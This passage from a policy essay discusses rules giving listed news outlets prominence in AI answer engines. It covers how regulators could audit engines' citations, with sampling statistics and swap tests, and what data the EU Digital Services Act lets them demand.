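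*Appeals* work where courts are independent, but they are slow. According to a separate page of the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that also received an FTC demand in 2025, won an injunction in August and kept it on appeal in October. NewsGuard had won no such protection by October 2026, eight months after it sued. If a regulator delisted the *Courier* a month before a local election, a ruling eight months later would come too late. The law could let an outlet keep its place until the appeal ends, but then RT would have kept its place too. A sensible compromise would be to remove outlets controlled by a foreign state immediately and keep every other outlet on the list until a court has ruled.

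A review date forces somebody to reconsider a listing, as Germany's three-year selections of private outlets do. If Hungary had listed M1 for three years in January 2010, the listing would have come up for renewal in January 2013, after most of M1's independent journalists had left. But the reviewer would have been the regulator that Orbán's government had just staffed, so a review helps only if people outside the government take part. Outside pressure can also be very slow. The European Commission opened legal proceedings against Hungary over matters that included its public media in December 2025, fifteen years after the first of Orbán's media laws.

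A *cap on the boost* is the only one of the five that limits the damage when the others fail. Suppose M1's page on the war has a relevance of 0.60 and the third-placed independent page has 0.75. With a boost capped at 0.05, M1 reaches 0.65 and stays out of the answer, whereas a reserved citation slot would put it in. The cap also gives a minister less reason to capture the list, since controlling it would change the result only when pages have similar scores. But the broadcasters would gain less than they have asked for, and in an emergency a small boost might not be enough to bring in the one confirmed report. A separate, larger boost could apply for a few days after an independent body declares an emergency, and lapse unless that body renews it.

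The cap would also make a broad test safer. The law could admit any outlet that meets the organisational conditions, then exclude those that a government or a hidden interest controls. Whoever wanted an outlet excluded would have to prove that control. This test would admit the BBC, the *Guardian* and the *Courier*, and exclude RT and the ferry company's *Gazette*. Whether M1 qualified would still depend on an honest decision by Hungary's regulator, and whether Al Jazeera qualified would depend on which experts judged it.

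Suppose a minister embarrassed by the inspection report persuaded the listing body to drop the *Courier*. In the earlier scoring example, the unlisted paper kept its citation when listed sources got a boost of 0.05 but lost it when they got 0.11. With the boost capped at the lower figure, the resident would still read about the corrosion.

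## Can anyone check which sources an engine favours?

A cap on the boost protects the *Courier* only if somebody can tell whether the company respects it. The boost is a number inside the engine, and outsiders see only the answers. They can still learn a good deal from an audit, which involves asking the engine many questions, then recording and classifying the sources it cites. Ofcom, for example, could use an audit to estimate how often an engine cites listed sources when people in Britain ask about the news.

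### Designing the audit

Auditors can miss the outlets they are looking for because of how they choose their questions. Kerche and colleagues dropped any event with fewer than five mentions in their news database. That was sensible for a study of nine countries, but the same rule in Britain would drop the ferry's inspection report, which only one paper has. An audit of local news needs some questions about stories that a single paper broke.

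The wording of a question can also change the result. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 55,393 trending searches in which phrasing strongly affected whether Google showed an AI Overview. Kerche and colleagues varied the wording by starting each question with a word picked at random from a list of eight that included "who", "why" and "could". One of them read 200 of the questions and found that 93% made sense without the original headline.

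Ofcom would also have to hold the language and location constant, and set the location in the way each engine reads it. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT uses the location an app declares, while Gemini uses the country of the internet connection. If Ofcom ran its test from a rented server in Ireland and declared no location, it would probably measure ChatGPT's answers for a user somewhere in the United States and Gemini's answers for a user in Ireland.

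A developer interface lets software send thousands of questions cheaply, but its answers may differ from those in the app. In the Icelandic study, the public broadcaster went from no citations to 50 with a change of output format and a few days' delay. Some interfaces also lack settings that an audit needs. Kerche and colleagues could not set Claude's location in four of their nine countries. Ofcom could send most questions through the interface, repeat a few hundred in the app, and reject the interface results if the two sets disagreed.

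Identical requests can also produce different answers, so Chen and Koudas sent each one twice. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question about nearby businesses shared only 23% of their recommendations.

The auditors then match each cited web address to an outlet. A broadcaster may have several sites, and a dozen national papers may carry the same agency report. If those papers are on the list and the agency isn't, the auditors have to decide whether a copy of the agency's text counts as a listed source. A few outlets receive most citations, which reduces the work of checking the matches by hand. The 500 sites that Kerche and colleagues checked accounted for 84.3% of the news sources in their data.

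Finally, the result needs a baseline. If listed sources appear in 40% of answers, that could be more or less than people would see elsewhere. Kerche and colleagues used the first ten results from three search engines as their baseline, but GPT-4o mini's shortfall in domestic news for local users was no longer significant when they compared it with Google alone. For a prominence rule, the best baseline is probably the same engine before the rule took effect.

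### Four ways to measure the result

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers citing a listed source | Answers with at least one listed source, divided by all answers | 4 answers out of 10: 40% |
| Position-weighted exposure | Weight the first citation 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3, then divide the listed sources' weight by the total | The broadcaster comes third of three: 0.33 ÷ 1.83 = 18% |
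| Concentration | Square each outlet's share of the citations and add the squares | Shares of 50%, 30% and 20%: 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 |
| Overlap (the Jaccard index) | Sources in both sets, divided by sources in either set | Two answers cite four different sources between them and share two: 0.5 |

The first measure is the easiest to explain, but engines that cite more sources score higher on it. Allaham and Diakopoulos counted an average of 14.7 sources per answer from ChatGPT and 7.3 from Gemini. Suppose every citation had a 10% chance of going to a listed source. An engine with three citations per answer would cite at least one listed source in 27% of its answers, and an engine with fifteen would do so in 79%, even though both choose listed sources at the same rate.

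Position weighting reduces this problem, because a source at the bottom of a long list adds little. But the result depends on which weights the auditors choose. Weights that fall more slowly, such as the 1, 0.63 and 0.5 often used for search results, would raise the broadcaster's exposure in third place from 18% to 23%. The weights should reflect how much attention each position gets, which may differ between a phone screen and a voice assistant.

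Concentration shows whether an engine keeps citing the same outlets. Dividing 1 by the concentration score gives the "effective number" of outlets, which is 2.6 in the table's example. Kerche and colleagues adapted the idea to answers that cite several outlets. They calculated the chance that an outlet picked at random from one answer matches one picked at random from another, and averaged it over all pairs of answers. An engine that cites the same ten outlets in every answer has a one-in-ten chance of a match, so its effective number is ten, however many answers the auditors collect.

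Another common measure is the Gini index, which is 0 when every site receives the same number of citations and approaches 1 when one site receives nearly all of them. Allaham and Diakopoulos found that ChatGPT had the highest score of the four engines, 0.65, even though it cited the most sources per answer. A regulator shouldn't rely on the Gini index alone, because an engine that divided all its citations equally among five broadcasters would score 0.

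The Jaccard index compares an engine's sources with those of a search engine, or with its own a month earlier. Its scores look lower than people expect. Two lists of 100 sites with 40 in common score only 0.25, the score Huang and colleagues found for an OpenAI model and Google's ordinary results. Citing few sources also lowers the score, so an engine that took all three of its sources from Google's ten links would score only 0.3.

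### How many questions are enough

These figures are estimates from a sample of questions. For a share *p* measured over *n* independent questions, the 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

If a source appears in 40% of an engine's answers to 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, so the true share is probably between 37% and 43%. Small audits are much less precise. IPPR's finding that the BBC appeared in 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews is based on 61 answers, so its margin of error is about 12.5 points.

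Auditors could also reach 1,000 answers by asking 200 questions five times each, but this gives them less information. How much less depends on the correlation between runs, which is 0 if two answers to the same question are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if every run gives the same result. With a correlation of 0.6, the 1,000 answers are worth about 294 independent ones:

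effective sample = 1,000 ÷ (1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6) = 1,000 ÷ 3.4 ≈ 294

The margin grows to about 5.6 points. Asking the 200 questions only once would give a margin of 6.8 points, and asking each a thousand times would still leave 5.3. New questions therefore help far more than repeats, although the auditors need some repeats to measure the correlation. The questions should also cover different stories, since an auditor learns much less from twenty questions about the Kelmouth ferry than from twenty about different events.

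The sample shrinks further when an engine gives no answer. If Google showed an AI Overview for only 58% of 1,000 questions, as in the test by Huang and colleagues, the margin of error would grow from 3 percentage points to 4.

Some measures, such as the effective number of outlets, have no simple formula for the margin of error. Kerche and colleagues estimated theirs with a bootstrap, redrawing their data at random 2,000 times, recalculating the measure each time and using the spread of the results. If Ofcom had asked each question five times, it would have to redraw whole questions, each with all five answers, or it would understate the margin.

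### Changing only the name

Suppose the audit finds that an engine cites the news agency in 40% of its answers and the *Courier* in 2%. The agency covers more stories, appears on more sites and may have a licensing deal, so we can't tell from citation counts alone whether the engine also favours the agency's name.

A swap test can show whether a model favours a source because it changes only the source's name. The auditors could repeat Khan and colleagues' test with a report about the ferry, putting the agency's name on it in some trials and the *Courier*'s in others. If the model chooses the report more often under the agency's name, the name must be the cause. In 100 comparisons, a model with no preference would choose the agency's version about 50 times, give or take 10, so 70 would be strong evidence of a preference.

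Khan and colleagues also replaced the outlets' names with facts about them. Models often responded differently to an outlet's age in years than to the year it was founded, though both give the same information. Auditors therefore need to present the source in the form the engine uses, such as a name, a web address or a logo's caption.

Outsiders can run a swap test only on part of an engine. They can give a model two texts through a developer interface, but they can't change the name on a page in the engine's index, so they can't test retrieval or, usually, reranking. Khan and colleagues conclude that predicting a model's preferences in real use requires testing it under similar conditions. The company could run such a test by swapping the names on retrieved pages in a copy of its live system, and a regulator could require it to do so.

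A swap test also doesn't show how many answers a preference affects. A model might strongly prefer the agency to the *Courier* but rarely have to choose between them, because the searches seldom find the *Courier*'s page. Citation counts would show how rarely answers cite the paper, so an audit needs both the counts and the swap test.

### What outsiders can't see

Displayed citations don't show everything an engine read, and some answers cite nothing. Tannenbaum, whose company sells AI visibility services, found no citations in 40 of 160 ChatGPT answers, and reports that answers to questions that produced no citations still named well-known brands. Auditors should therefore record the outlets an answer names as well as those it links to.

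Engines also change without notice. In September 2025, the non-profit AlgorithmWatch searched Google for information about the German government and easily got AI Overviews, several of which still named Olaf Scholz as chancellor. In later tests, the summaries appeared less often. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* suggests that Google may have been responding to a complaint, but that there could be another cause. An audit that ran from September to October would have mixed results from two versions of the product. Running the whole test within a few days reduces this risk.

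Personal settings also make checking harder, because chatbots increasingly remember what users like and Google's users can choose preferred sources. Kerche and colleagues asked single questions with no chat history, which makes engines easier to compare but can't show what a long-standing user sees. This limit is fairly minor for a prominence rule, which would mainly govern the default. Volunteers could also donate their chat histories to show how far real answers depart from the default.

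Listed outlets may also have a low share because many of them block AI crawlers. An audit should therefore record which listed outlets were blocking the engine on the day of the test. Suppose listed sources appear in 40 of 100 answers, and for 20 of the other questions the engine could not access any relevant listed page. Leaving out those 20 questions gives the fair figure of 40 out of 80, or 50%.

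### What regulators can demand

A regulator could answer most of these questions from the company's own records. For each test question, it could ask for the search terms, the pages the engine retrieved, their scores before and after any boost, and the pages that reached the model. In the earlier example with a boost of 0.11, the records would show that the engine had found the *Courier*'s investigation and dropped it only because of the boost. If the regulator asked only for the records of its own test questions, it would not see anyone's private conversations.

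The nearest existing power is in the EU's Digital Services Act, which puts its strictest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search, which includes AI Overviews, and Microsoft's Bing already had these duties. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission added ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra obligations (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). So the answer engines with the most users are covered, but smaller ones such as Perplexity are not. Bruns's notes on a September conference, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (2026), list only Google, Bing and ChatGPT as designated search engines.

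It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the rules cover. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called it a "hybrid service" because it can answer questions with or without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine say in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that 159.1 million people in the EU use its search function, which is only part of its total audience. They think there is a case for treating the ordinary chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission disagrees, an answer about the ferry might fall under the rules only when ChatGPT searched the web to produce it.

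Designated companies have to assess the risks their services pose, including risks to media pluralism. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's assessment should cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility. Under Article 40, regulators can require a company to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms (Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, a law firm's copy of the text). In April 2026, after a complaint from newspaper publishers, Italy's communications regulator asked the Commission to assess AI Overviews and AI Mode under the DSA (Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026)).

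Article 40 also lets researchers studying risks to the EU ask for data already public on the service, such as ChatGPT's visible answers. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can ask for internal data. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples, including data used to personalise recommendations, the results of A/B tests (trials of two versions of a feature on different users) and logs of changes to content moderation systems. A company's commercial interests do not automatically justify a refusal. The regulator may instead tighten the conditions, for example by letting researchers analyse the data only in a secure system.

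But a company can object that the data does not exist. If OpenAI deleted its reranking scores after each answer, no researcher could obtain them. A prominence law would therefore have to require companies to keep those records.

The route for vetted researchers has also been slow. It opened in October 2025, and national regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). None of the applicants had obtained data by then (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). One team waited about 80 working days to learn that its application for TikTok data had failed on five of seven points, even though two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure (DSA Observatory, *If at first you don’t succeed*, 2026).

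AlgorithmWatch applied in the first week for figures on how many people still visit websites after a Google search. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access, but on 16 September Bruns reported the data researcher Katrin Weller as saying that regulators had approved no applications for internal data. Weller also said that companies' data catalogues were highly superficial, and that outsiders understand search engines' data much less well than social media's.

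The DSA's yearly independent audits may be a better model for enforcement, because they don't depend on researchers' applications. The pornography site Pornhub argued in its 2026 risk assessment that checking every visitor's age would push people to less safe sites. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors. But this was the second such rating in a row, so an auditor's rating doesn't change much unless a regulator acts on it. An auditor of answer engines would also have no standard to apply, since the DSA doesn't specify how often any kind of news source should appear.

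### A test that a regulator could enforce

A duty to give listed sources "appropriate" prominence is hard to enforce because the company and the regulator can both defend their own reading of the word. A law could instead define the test in advance. For a duty to cite listed sources, it might state:

1. The regulator tests the app as a new user in the UK would see it, with no history or changed settings.
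2. Every three months it draws news questions, one per story and some of them local, until 1,000 are eligible. It keeps them secret until the test is over.
3. A question is eligible if a listed source had published a relevant page that the engine was allowed to read. People independent of the company judge relevance.
4. The target is that 40% of answers link to a listed source, and a link counts only if the page supports the sentence it is attached to.
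5. The company fails if the result is below 37% in two tests in a row.
6. The company keeps the retrieval records for the test questions and a dated log of changes to its ranking.
7. The regulator also reports how often answers cite the outlet that broke the story, and reviews the rule if that share falls.

The 40% is an example, and somebody would have to justify the real target. The fifth clause allows for sampling error. An engine whose true share is 40% would fall below 37% in about one test in forty, so it would almost never fail twice by chance. One with a true share of 35% would fail both tests about 80% of the time. If the regulator instead asked 200 questions five times, and widened the allowance to match the larger margin of error, it would catch that engine only about 17% of the time.

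The test has weaknesses. A company that aimed for 38% would usually escape. The third and fourth clauses would be expensive to apply, because people would have to judge hundreds of answers every quarter. Secrecy would also fail if the company recognised the regulator's accounts and treated them differently, so the regulator would have to compare its results with answers that ordinary users volunteered.

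Anyone with a phone can check whether a panel of listed sources appears beside an answer. To check a rule that the engine must search for Kelmouth by name, the regulator needs the search terms, which some developer interfaces already show. A cap on the boost is the hardest rule to check from outside, because boosts of 0.05 and 0.11 lead to the same citations for most questions. The regulator would have to see the scores.
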